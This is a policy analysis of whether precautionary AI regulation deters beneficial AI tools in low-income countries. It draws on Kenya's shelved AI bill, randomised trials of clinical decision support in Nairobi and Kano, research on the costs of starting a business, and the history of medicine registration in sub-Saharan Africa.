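# Do precautionary AI rules deter beneficial deployments in low-income settings?

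## How a safety rule can keep a useful product off the market

A precautionary rule imposes requirements on a product before anyone has shown that it causes harm, because lawmakers think it could. Governments in Africa, Asia and elsewhere are writing such rules for artificial intelligence. Critics expect the rules to shut out small developers who build tools for clinics and farms in low-income settings, where most users are poor and public services are limited. Defenders reply that unchecked tools hurt the people least able to recover from a mistake.

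In 2026, a Kenyan Senate committee rejected the country's AI bill because it expected heavy fines, criminal exposure and continuing compliance duties to push local developers out of a young market (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). On the other side, Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that AI increasingly shapes hiring, lending and insurance, and that institutions must answer for the outcomes. The bill never came into force, so neither side could point to a measured effect.

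### Four kinds of rule

Regulatory rules work in quite different ways, though much of the argument about "regulation" treats them as one thing. They differ most in what happens when a regulator does nothing.

| Kind of rule | Who must act | When | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing: official permission to do a kind of business at all | The firm applies and the regulator decides | Before the firm opens | The firm stays shut |
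| Prior approval: clearance of one particular product | The firm submits the product and the regulator decides | Before sale or use | The product waits |
| Pre-deployment assessment: a study of the product's risks | The developer or the organisation using the product | Before use | Use can begin once the study is complete, unless the law also demands a review |
| Disclosure requirement: telling users or a regulator what a system is, what it does or how it was made | The developer or the organisation using the product | Usually at launch | The product stays on the market |

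Under licensing or prior approval, an understaffed regulator can keep a product off the market without refusing it, just by not responding to the application. A legislature can reduce this problem by counting an application as approved if the regulator doesn't respond within a fixed number of days, which makes prior approval much more like a disclosure requirement.

Governments also impose several kinds of requirement at once, and the combination can be harmful even when each requirement alone would not be. *The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) lists the common steps for starting an ordinary company across 85 countries. An entrepreneur might need an operating licence, an authorisation from the health ministry and an environmental declaration, and might also have to notify the municipality of the opening date.

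### Four ways to deter

The most familiar deterrent is a fixed compliance cost, which stays about the same however many users the product has. The same cost is a heavier burden where incomes are lower. According to Djankov and colleagues, the official fees for starting a company in 1999 were $280 in Canada and $256 in Mozambique. That was about 1.5% of a year's average income in Canada and more than a full year's average income in Mozambique.

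Delay is a separate burden, because the developer pays salaries while waiting and users go without the product's benefits. In Georgia in 1999, an entrepreneur could complete the official steps alone in 69 business days for $375, or hire an advisory firm that finished in three days for $610. The extra $235, over a third of the country's average yearly income, is a rough price for avoiding the wait.

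When a rule's requirements are unclear, a developer cannot tell which documents will satisfy the regulator and so cannot budget for them. Even in France, the magazine *L'Entreprise* warned founders that something was always missing from the registration file and that most founders ended up using a lawyer. A large company already employs one, but a small developer (a start-up, a non-profit, a university team or a small firm without compliance staff) has to find the money to hire one.

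A safety rule can also expose individuals to prison, which is a more personal risk than a fine that can at worst close a company. According to Ngugi, the Kenyan bill provided for fines of up to 5 million shillings or a percentage of turnover, and for up to two years in prison for offences that included harmful deepfakes. It seems plausible that even a small chance of prosecution would put off a university researcher, who has a salary to lose and little to gain from the product's success. The research on business entry discussed below does not test this prediction.

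### A worked example

In this invented example, two health apps each face a compliance cost of $20,000. One has 10 million users, so the cost is a fifth of a cent per user. The other works in a single regional language and has 20,000 users, so the cost is a dollar per user, 500 times as much.

Now suppose the rule also makes each app wait while a regulator checks it. For a given product the check is worth having if

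p × h > F/N + (1 − p) × b × T

where

- p is the chance that the check finds the product harmful and stops it;
- h is the harm per user that a stopped product would have done;
- F is the fixed compliance cost and N the number of users;
- b is the average yearly benefit per user of products that pass;
- T is the delay in years.

The left side is the harm avoided per user. The right side is each user's share of the compliance cost plus the benefit lost in waiting.

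Suppose the benefit is $5 per user per year, the delay is one year and the chance of stopping a harmful product is one in twenty. The delay then costs $4.75 per user for both apps. If a harmful version would send home one patient in a hundred with an untreated disease, at a loss of $10,000 each, h is $100 and the check avoids an average of $5 of harm per user. The total cost per user is just over $4.75 for the large app, so the check is barely worthwhile, and $5.75 for the small app, so the check is not worthwhile. If the delay were one month, the total costs would fall to about 40 cents and $1.40, and the check would easily be worthwhile for both.

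A crop-advice app might do only $10 of harm per user if it went wrong. In that case, a year's wait is far too long at any scale, and a month's wait is worthwhile only for the large app. How long a wait is justified therefore depends heavily on p and h, the two numbers people debating AI bills are least likely to have.

The formula includes costs and benefits to everyone, whereas a developer looks at its own budget. If the developer of the small health app has only 80 cents per user to spend on compliance, the app never launches. Over the app's five-year life, users then lose every year of benefit instead of one, a loss of $23.75 per user compared with the same $5 of avoided harm. Critics worry about this case, and it can arise even when the app would do patients far more than a dollar's worth of good, because the developer doesn't receive that benefit as revenue.

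### When a check helps the seller

The formula treats the number of users as given, and here defenders have a good reply: a credible check can raise it.

The argument comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. Only the owners know how good their cars are. Suppose the cars' worth to their owners is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value any car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. Every car ought to be sold, because buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth a half to its owner and three quarters to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls to three quarters, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, which lowers the average again. At every price, the average car on offer is worth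 less to buyers than they would have to pay, so no cars are sold.

A district clinic choosing diagnostic software is in much the same position as Akerlof's buyer. If its staff cannot tell a carefully tested tool from a poor copy, they will pay only what the average tool is worth to them, and the developer who spent money on testing cannot earn it back. Akerlof thought the problem was worse in poor countries, and described Indian housewives checking rice from the bazaar for stones of the same colour that had been added on purpose. In his account, dishonest sellers cheat buyers and also drive honest businesses out of the market.

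Licensing is one of the remedies in the paper, along with guarantees and brand names, which suit firms that already have money or a reputation. A start-up has neither, so it may gain more from public certification of its quality than a multinational would. If certification attracts enough buyers, the compliance cost per user falls.

Still, a standard may not be worth having even where there is a lemons problem. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, modelled markets in which buyers cannot judge quality and found that a minimum quality standard may or may not leave society better off. And if developers can get certification with a bribe, buyers learn nothing from it, while honest developers still have to pay for it.

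### What research on business entry found

Economists have studied the rules for starting a company far more than rules for AI. Djankov and colleagues recorded the official steps, time and fees required in 1999 to start a standard firm, which they defined as a domestically owned limited company with 5 to 50 employees in each country's largest city. They split the countries into four groups by income.

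| Average for | Procedures | Business days | Fees, as a share of yearly income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest quarter of countries | 6.8 | 24.5 | 10% |
| Poorest quarter of countries | 11.9 | 63.8 | 108% |

These figures assume that officials cause no delays and that the entrepreneur knows every step from the start, so they leave out uncertainty and probably understate the real burden. In an earlier test of that burden, the economist Hernando de Soto's team registered a one-employee garment factory on the outskirts of Lima in 1983, following every required step. It took 289 days and cost $1,231, or three years of wages, according to a later survey also titled *The Regulation of Entry*.

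Djankov and colleagues did not find better products or less pollution in countries with heavier entry rules, as would be expected if the rules protected the public. Countries with more entry procedures had fewer firms certified under ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management, and no fewer deaths from accidental poisoning. They also had more corruption and larger unofficial economies. The poorer half of the sample showed no such benefits either, although the link with corruption was weaker there.

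This comparison across countries cannot establish cause. A country with very poor products and weak courts might regulate heavily for good reason and still have bad outcomes. The team found no sign of benefits after allowing for press freedom and the quality of the courts, but said they could not dismiss this explanation. The study's relevance to AI is also limited because its standard firm was exempt from industry-specific requirements. It provides a good deal of evidence about general permission to trade, but almost none about safety checks on a particular product.

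If entry rules keep firms out, easing them should increase the number of formal firms. Bruhn and McKenzie (2014), in *Entry Regulation and the Formalization of Microenterprises in Developing Countries*, reviewed more than a decade of such reforms and found that most led to at most a modest rise in that number. They concluded that most informal firms do not seem to gain on balance from registering. Floridi, Demena and Wagner (2019), in *Shedding light on the shadows of informality*, pointed out that this review covered nine studies and did not use a systematic search. But they also found a weak overall effect when they pooled 568 estimates from 18 studies in eight developing countries.

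Field experiments have had similar results. The research network J-PAL reviewed seven randomised trials and four other studies with comparison groups in *Encouraging micro and small enterprises to formalize* (2022). In Sri Lanka and Brazil, researchers refunded the registration fee and explained the process, but registrations did not rise. In Colombia, free registration combined with meetings raised the share of firms operating formally by 5.5 percentage points, but the effect disappeared within a year.

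Most of these studies followed firms that were already trading without registration. The rule had not kept those firms off the market, so the results do not prove that compliance costs matter little. Floridi and colleagues note that where simpler procedures did raise registrations, the rise came mainly from new formal firms rather than from informal ones switching over. New firms are the better comparison for a developer deciding whether to launch. Still, the research gives reason to doubt that cutting a fee will by itself bring large numbers of small operators under the rules.

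### Weak enforcement and demanding buyers

Informal businesses account for more than 70% of employment in low- and middle-income countries, according to J-PAL. This suggests that many existing rules are only loosely enforced there. Someone who shares a crop-advice chatbot by phone may never hear from a regulator.

Enforcement changes behaviour where it happens. When Brazilian inspectors warned firms that they faced fines and closure, registration rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, from a base of 5.6 to 7.5%. In Bangladesh, visits from tax officials affected only firms with higher revenue. Enforcement can also punish people for not meeting a condition they had no way to meet. Most street vendors in Dar es Salaam had no fixed address and so could not get a licence. The DCED, a donor committee on enterprise development, cites a study in which the share of vendors who had been evicted rose from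 36% in 2003 to 70% in 2007.

Even if no inspector enforces a safety rule, buyers and funders may still press developers to comply with it. PEDL, a research programme on private enterprise in low-income countries, summarises Bruhn and McKenzie as finding that firms are more likely to register when customers and suppliers demand it. A hospital or health ministry has good reason to ask for legal papers before buying diagnostic software, and a donor or investor has reason to ask before funding its development. The studies looked mainly at shops and other small businesses, so applying the finding to funders of AI is an inference, though a plausible one.

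If this argument holds, the burden falls mainly on developers who want to sell to public clinics, since they have to comply or give up. In a country with few inspectors, developers who sell careless tools directly to patients can ignore the law. A rule meant to remove bad products could therefore remove some of the better ones first. A later section discusses how regulators might design rules to avoid this.

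### What would count as evidence

To show that a rule deterred useful products, researchers need a comparison group of similar developers or countries that did not face the rule over the same period. Otherwise, a fall in launches after a law takes effect could reflect a recession or a drop in donor money. Even with this comparison, results can depend on the start date researchers choose. Floridi and colleagues recount that estimates of the effect of one Brazilian tax and registration reform changed depending on whether researchers dated its start to November or December.

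The rule also has to be in force. A bill may frighten investors, which can do damage, but a study of that fear measures expectations about a law, not the effect of complying with one.

Products that never appeared are the hardest to count because no agency keeps a register of abandoned apps. Surveys of the barriers that firms report can suggest where to look, but it would be better to count applications that developers began and then abandoned, or products sold in a neighbouring country with similar incomes and no such rule. Some of the missing products would have been harmful, so the count also has to include what the check stopped and what developers fixed to pass it. Without those figures, h and p can't be filled in, and a long list of missing products could mean either that the rule failed or that it worked.

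## What AI has delivered in low-income settings and what holds it back

For most AI tools in clinics and on farms, nobody has measured how much users would lose by waiting for a regulator's check. The best evidence comes from a few recent studies, mainly of software that advises health workers. The benefits look smaller in the studies that follow patients more closely.

### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

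Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, so clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gives its officers a tool called AI Consult. As an officer fills in a patient's electronic record, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o, and the reply appears as a coloured light. Green means no concern, yellow means there is optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must read before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

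Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 of the clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which made an independent test worthwhile.

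In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published that test, a randomised trial at the same network, as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed results for 9,347 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

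Those raw rates are slightly misleading because the two groups came from a different mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the team estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more, so it may have helped a little or not at all. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, and estimated that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

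Penda records about 1,000 visits a day. If the trial's best estimate held for all of them, a rule that kept the tool out for a year would lead to roughly 1,800 extra treatment failures. The plausible range runs from 4,700 extra failures to about 365 fewer. Most failures would not involve death or hospital admission, which made up at most 31 of the 196 failures in the trial.

Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of the language model at 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The hypothetical $20,000 compliance cost from the previous section would add 5 cents to each Penda visit in the first year, which is more than the model itself costs. It would add 55 cents per visit for a network a tenth of the size.

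### Bad advice, and good advice ignored

In February 2024, Penda introduced an earlier version of AI Consult, which officers used by pressing a button. Penda's own quality team then scored the advice in 100 randomly chosen cases and found nothing unsafe, though one case had too little documentation to judge.

However, a panel of physicians that later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often an inappropriate medicine (*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, 2026). Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, but follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

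The two reviews probably differ because the reviewers had different ideas of what counts as harmful. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, because if 7.8% of the advice was harmful, a random sample of 99 cases would include no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries. The disagreement is a fairly good argument for having someone other than the developer check the advice, even when the developer is as conscientious as Penda seems to have been.

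The version used in the randomised trial gave better advice, at least in its red warnings. Experts rated 1,000 of these warnings and found 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in only about a fifth of cases and ignored it in nearly a quarter. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified 72% of the time. Since nearly all the advice was sound, most of these cases were probably missed chances to improve care. A regulator that checked only the software's answers would miss this problem.

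### A less favourable result in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a similar idea at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, with a stricter way of judging quality. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was the revised one.

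The study covered 660 patient visits to 21 health workers. The team used only 491 visits for the physicians' ratings, because a software error had at first shown every physician the unassisted plan before the assisted one.

The health workers liked the tool and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes also preferred the assisted plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

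This casts some doubt on the error reductions at Penda, where reviewers also worked from written records. A record can look complete and sensible while leaving out a symptom nobody asked about. But the two tools differ, and the Kano experiment could not measure patients' recovery because the model's advice never influenced their treatment.

The Nigerian clinics also had trouble with laboratory tests. The World Bank cites McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues (2024), *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic*, as evidence that a model recommended too many tests, following habits common in high-income countries. Abaluck and colleagues wrote their instructions to the model with this problem in mind. The model led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add negative tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. It did not significantly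 increase the number of cases detected.

A stronger model might do better, but it may not make up for much of what a short consultation misses. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better than GPT-4o, and regard their result as a snapshot. But when Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

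### Who had to give permission

All three clinical studies needed approval, but mostly for research on patients.

| Study | Who approved it | What happened to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | The health ministry, the Digital Health Agency, Nairobi County and a research ethics committee; the national science commission also took part in approval and consultation | Clinicians could use it in ordinary care |
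| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | A research ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission | Clinicians could use it in ordinary care |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Ethics committees at Yale University and in Kano State | Physicians treated every patient without it |

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, so the randomised trial did not need a device exemption of the kind researchers elsewhere might have to request. Kenya's Data Protection Act did apply, and the team removed names, contact details and identity numbers before the model processed a record. In Kano, the researchers themselves decided, for ethical reasons, not to use the AI's advice in patients' care.

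There is no sign that a rule on AI products held these tools back, but the sample favours well-supported projects. OpenAI staff took part in the first Penda study, and the Gates Foundation funded both the randomised trial and the Kano study. A local start-up might have found four or five separate approvals much harder to obtain, and if it had given up, there would be no trial of its tool to include here.

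### Forecasts for farmers

The strongest farming evidence comes from Telangana, a state in southern India. The average holding there is one hectare, and the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. The monsoon's start date varies a great deal, and farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when it will begin.

In *The value of forecasts* (2025), Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages into three groups. One group received an early forecast of when the monsoon would start, another received insurance and the third received neither. Farmers who got the forecast updated their expectations, then changed how much land they cultivated, which crops they chose, what they spent on inputs and what business they did off the farm. An earlier paper on the trial, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*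 (2024), found that farmers cultivated more land when the forecast was better than they had expected. The World Bank puts the forecast's benefits at more than half of those from large irrigation schemes.

This was less clearly a success for AI. The World Bank describes the forecasts as AI-generated, but J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* attributes them to the Potsdam Institute for Climate and to recent advances in weather modelling. The institute predicts the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead, and tests against the past fifty years suggest that it is right about 73% of the time. The trial is good evidence that farmers benefit from an accurate forecast. An AI system's forecasts should be worth as much to them, provided they are equally accurate.

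It is also unclear whether the Telangana researchers needed anyone's permission to issue a forecast. India's agriculture ministry was directly involved in later work. It entered a partnership on forecast messages in 2023, according to *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*, an entry in the experiment registry of PxD, which runs digital services for farmers. PxD described a further round for the 2025 growing season in *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. A permission requirement is unlikely to stop a project that has a ministry's backing, but a private developer of a crop-advice app does not have that backing.

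The World Bank's case for AI that advises farmers on their own crops rests more on potential than on measured results. Agricultural advisers are scarce, and software could reach far more people. But the World Bank warns that farmers must know local conditions well enough to judge whether a recommendation suits their land. Wrong advice about a pest in one field is much harder to notice than a wrong monsoon forecast, which anyone can check against the date the rain arrives. The farmer may blame a poor harvest on the weather or the seed.

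### Where the older method won

Governments have also tried using AI to find the people who most need help. In Bangladesh, researchers worked with the government and the charity GiveDirectly on a cash programme for the poorest 21% of the population. They trained a model on patterns in mobile phone records and compared it with the established method, which predicts poverty from a survey of what each household owns.

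The phone model identified 32% of the poor households, and the asset survey identified 52%. Handing out the money at random would have reached 21%. The researchers could not link phone records to about 6% of households, and only 45% of households thought the phone method was fair. A government in a hurry might still choose it because it saves the expense of visiting every household, but most of the money would go to households that aren't poor.

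During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used phone records and satellite images to send emergency cash, and missed fewer poor people than it would have by choosing the poorest areas. Choosing by area is cruder than using a household survey, which may explain part of the better result. The government ran the programme in both Togo and Bangladesh, so licensing private developers would not have changed much. A pre-deployment assessment might have helped in Bangladesh if it had compared the model with the method already in use.

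AI has done better at reading medical images. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screening for diabetic eye disease saw nearly 40% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients who got an immediate result from AI were 30% more likely to follow up on a referral than those who waited for a person to grade the image. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis has a longer record, which a later section covers.

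Evidence of this quality is rare. A review described by the World Bank used the language model GPT-5 to help screen more than 280,000 papers in March 2026 and found 9,762 on AI health tools. Only 57 of these tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in a low-resource setting, and only 17 of the 57 measured its effect on patients' health or on the quantity, quality or cost of care.

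The World Bank summarises this by saying that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure such effects. This slightly overstates the shortage, because the reviewers had already excluded work on specialist care and richer settings before arriving at the 17 studies that make up the 0.2%, and some of that work may have measured effects too. Still, a health ministry in a poor country has only 17 relevant studies for a very wide range of products, and a regulator asked to approve one of those products would usually have no local trial to go on.

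### What firms and governments say holds them back

A World Bank survey suggests that lack of knowledge and cost limit firms' use of AI in poorer countries more than regulation does. The Bank asked formal businesses with at least five employees why they did not use AI or, if they did, what most limited further use. The sample included 3,813 firms in six developing countries: 1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. "Laws and regulations" was one of the seven answers in the results and came third at best, behind lack of knowledge and cost.

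This is evidence against the view that rules are the main barrier, but it is weaker than it looks because each firm could choose only one answer. If every firm thought regulation was its second-biggest problem, the survey would record no concern about it.

The firms also answered as users of AI, who see a rule's effects only indirectly. If a developer raises its price to cover compliance costs, the customer will say AI is too expensive. If a developer abandons a product, its would-be customers never hear of it and may well answer that they don't know enough about AI.

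The World Bank's survey of governments provides even less evidence about regulation. The Bank sent it to authorities in 129 economies, and the results on obstacles cover 57, including 24 that are low-income or lower-middle-income. For services that deal directly with the public, these governments mainly named poor skills, poor connectivity and a lack of AI in local languages. For work inside government, the main problem was usually data, which may be scattered across paper files and old computer systems.

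None of the seven obstacles reported for public services was a law or a regulator, so the results can't show how regulation compares with other obstacles. For internal work, one answer combined legal concerns with privacy, ethics, security and social concerns. Another was a lack of policies and standards, which means having too few rules. Governments also write the rules, and may not be the first to notice when one gets in the way.

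A third survey comes closer to reaching developers but leaves out many of the small ones. In June 2025 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private investment, surveyed more than 2,200 companies that it backs directly or through funds. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that roughly 40% of those in emerging markets used AI in some form. The sample excluded several of the corporation's funds, including Startup Catalyst and SME Ventures, where, judging by their names, small developers would be easiest to find. A survey of people who build AI tools in Africa and South Asia, including those who started on a product and gave up, would be more useful.

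Some obstacles would remain even without AI regulation. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2024, and a typical smartphone there costs about 60% of a month's income, so many of the poorest users would still be out of reach. When researchers in Rwanda recorded consultations so that a language model could advise on referrals, nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

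Rules do appear among the obstacles for businesses in general, beyond AI. In Bangladesh, firms rank the cost of complying with regulations among the main barriers to adopting new hardware or software, and large firms are especially likely to say so. This counts slightly against the argument that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, though small firms may be escaping the rules, as the weak enforcement described earlier would suggest.

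Ordinary business rules can stop a small developer before any AI rule applies. A new company in Ethiopia must show a lease on a physical office to get a tax number, which excludes a programmer working from home. Elsewhere, currency controls can make it hard to pay a foreign company for access to its language model. Larger firms often get around such restrictions, but the World Bank reports that smaller ones cannot. Dropping an AI bill would solve neither problem.

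## Medicine registration in sub-Saharan Africa

Medicines provide the longest record of prior approval in poor countries. Important drugs have often reached African patients years after they reached patients in rich countries, but prior approval caused only part of the delay. Companies often applied late or answered regulators' questions slowly, and regulators have since become much faster by using each other's work.

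### Three steps to approval

A medicine or vaccine bought with aid money typically goes through three steps. The manufacturer first applies to a regulator in a rich country, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency. Many makers of generic medicines apply in India or China instead.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then carries out its own assessment, called prequalification, which covers the product's quality, safety and efficacy, and whether it suits conditions in poorer countries. Prequalification doesn't authorize sales, but large buyers such as UNICEF and the Global Fund usually require either it or approval by a regulator they trust. Finally, the manufacturer applies for registration separately in each country where it wants to sell the product.

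### Where the years went

Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues (2016), in *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, studied 205 vaccines and medicines that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012. The team, based at the Gates Foundation, found that products typically took four to seven years to go from their first application anywhere to approval in the last of 20 sub-Saharan countries.

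The figure is for the last country to register a product, so patients elsewhere in the region waited less. It also includes the first regulator's review, which would have happened even if no African country required registration. But every product in the sample eventually reached poorer countries, so the study leaves out products that never did.

| Stage | Typical time | Time spent waiting for the company |
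|---|---|---|
| Prequalification of a medicine that a rich-country regulator had approved | 4 months | Not given |
| Prequalification of a vaccine that a rich-country regulator had approved | 16 months | 9 months |
| Prequalification of a generic medicine from an emerging market | 27 months | 16 months |
| National approval in sub-Saharan Africa | 1 to 2 years | Not given |
| Gap between a new drug's first and last applications | 52 months | The company chooses when to apply |
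| The same gap for a vaccine | 78 months | The company chooses when to apply |

These times overlap, so they can't be added up. If a company makes its last application for a new drug 52 months after its first, and the last country takes one to two years to decide, the whole process takes roughly five and a half to six and a half years. The last regulator's review makes up a fifth to a third of that time, and the gap between the first and last applications makes up the rest.

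The rules were still partly responsible for late applications. Manufacturers told the researchers that they often had to wait for a certificate of registration in a rich country. Each African regulator also required different documents, so a company had to prepare a new file for each country. But the researchers found that large companies gave these countries low priority because they expected to earn little there, and simpler paperwork might not have changed that. The study doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed to the delays.

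Drug companies were slow to answer questions during prequalification for similarly mixed reasons. Makers of generics often lacked staff or put richer markets first, and many applied to WHO with serious gaps in their safety or quality data. The same companies usually met the required standards when they applied in the United States. A small developer of medical software might also struggle to answer a regulator's questions quickly, but would be less likely to have a richer market to put first.

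National regulators often repeated laboratory tests and factory inspections that WHO or a foreign regulator had already done. They had few staff to do this work. In 2015, the regulators of five East African countries had a total of 600 staff for 144 million people, while Britain's had 900 for 63 million, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Gates Foundation aims to cut drug registration times by 50%*.

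Ahonkhai and colleagues had complete records for prequalification, but their partners supplied dates for only some of the national approvals. The study also focused on products for infectious diseases that UN agencies buy. A cancer drug that patients pay for themselves could easily have had a different registration history.

### Two drugs that companies filed late

Tenofovir is an HIV drug with fewer known side effects than some older drugs that African clinics relied on. The FDA approved it in October 2001. In December 2002, its American maker, Gilead, announced a reduced price for 68 developing countries, and later extended the offer to 97. But by early 2006 the company had applied for registration in only 11 of 53 African countries, according to *Registration problems for antiretrovirals in Africa*, a letter from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières.

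Most African regulators had no application for tenofovir to review, so they could not have approved it faster. They and regulators elsewhere had dealt with similar drugs. For example, efavirenz, another HIV medicine, was registered in 49 developing countries.

Late submission and slow review both delayed the HIV drug tenofovir in South Africa. Gilead did not complete its application until late 2005, about four years after the US approval. The regulator then took nearly 18 months to license a version made by Gilead's local partner, according to *Tenofovir and Truvada licensed in South Africa*, a report by the HIV news service aidsmap.

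The history of bedaquiline, a drug for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, is less favourable to regulators. According to the manufacturer's own record, Johnson & Johnson's *SIRTURO® Registration Status as of 31st May 2018* (2018), the FDA approved the drug in December 2012 and South Africa followed in October 2014. The company did not apply in Tanzania, Kenya, Burundi, Ghana or Nigeria until 2016, more than three years after the US approval.

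None of those five countries had reached a decision by the end of May 2018, although the company had applied through a WHO scheme with a promised decision time of 90 days. Tanzania's review had already lasted 26 months. Regulators may have spent some of that time waiting for the company's answers, but this is unlikely to explain all five cases.

A slower regulator may also have a reason for caution. Kyrgyzstan and Azerbaijan rejected bedaquiline because the company did not yet have results from phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually come before approval. The FDA had been willing to approve it without them.

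Under prior approval, a company can keep a product out of ordinary use in a small market by not applying for approval. MSF argued that nobody can blame the regulator when this happens, which is fair, but the approval rule is still partly responsible. MSF wanted to buy tenofovir and Gilead had agreed to sell it, at $208 per patient per year compared with $4,934 in Spain. Yet South African doctors needed special authorisation for each patient, which also made it impossible to keep a reserve. In December 2005, MSF's project there was at one point down to two bottles, according to MSF's *Gilead's Tenofovir Access Program for Developing Countries*.

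A country could avoid this problem by automatically accepting any drug that a trusted regulator has approved. It would still need to confirm that the imported tablets were the product the regulator had approved, and to catch the occasional drug that didn't suit local patients. Ahonkhai and colleagues mention a tuberculosis treatment that African countries could not use because its maker had not tested it in people with HIV.

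### Using another regulator's review

Most African countries have chosen a more cautious form of regulatory reliance, in which one regulator uses another's review instead of repeating all of it. The main scheme is WHO's collaborative registration procedure. The manufacturer submits the same file that WHO or a trusted regulator has assessed, and WHO gives the national regulator the full assessment and inspection reports. The national regulator still makes its own decision, but agrees to do so within 90 days. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) gives the limit as 90 working days for products that a trusted foreign regulator has approved.

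By the end of 2025, countries worldwide had made 1,712 registrations in this way, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Roldão Santos, a WHO officer, reports that products already approved by a trusted regulator took a median of 111 working days to register in 2025. That is about five months, including time spent waiting for the company, compared with one to two years for national approval in the earlier study. The improvement has not been steady, since the median was 76 working days in 2022 and 131 in 2023.

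Some African regulators also review applications jointly. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia set up a scheme called ZaZiBoNa in 2013, and most of southern Africa has since joined. A company sends the same application to at least two countries. One country's experts review it, a second country's experts check their work, and regulators meet every quarter to agree on a recommendation. Each country then decides for itself whether to register the medicine.

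*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) reported that the median time to a recommendation was nine months in most years, but 18 months in 2018. Two of its four researchers worked for Zimbabwe's regulator, which coordinates the scheme. For comparison, *A rapid assessment of the National Regulatory Systems for medical products* put the average time for national registration in southern Africa at 501 days.

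East African countries run a similar scheme. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 documents on these efforts and found that East Africa's joint reviews had become more than twice as fast.

| Scheme | Earlier or comparison time | Time under the scheme | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO collaborative procedure | 1 to 2 years for national approval | Median of 111 working days in 2025 | Nothing, as this includes the national decision |
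| ZaZiBoNa | Average of 501 days for national registration | Median of 9 months in 2019 | Each country's decision |
| East African joint review | Median of 553 days in 2015 | Median of 259 days in 2023 | Each country's decision, which takes a median of 7 months |
| Continental listing pilot | 2 to 4 years for separate national reviews | Average of 194 to 208 days | Each country's decision, which took as little as two weeks |

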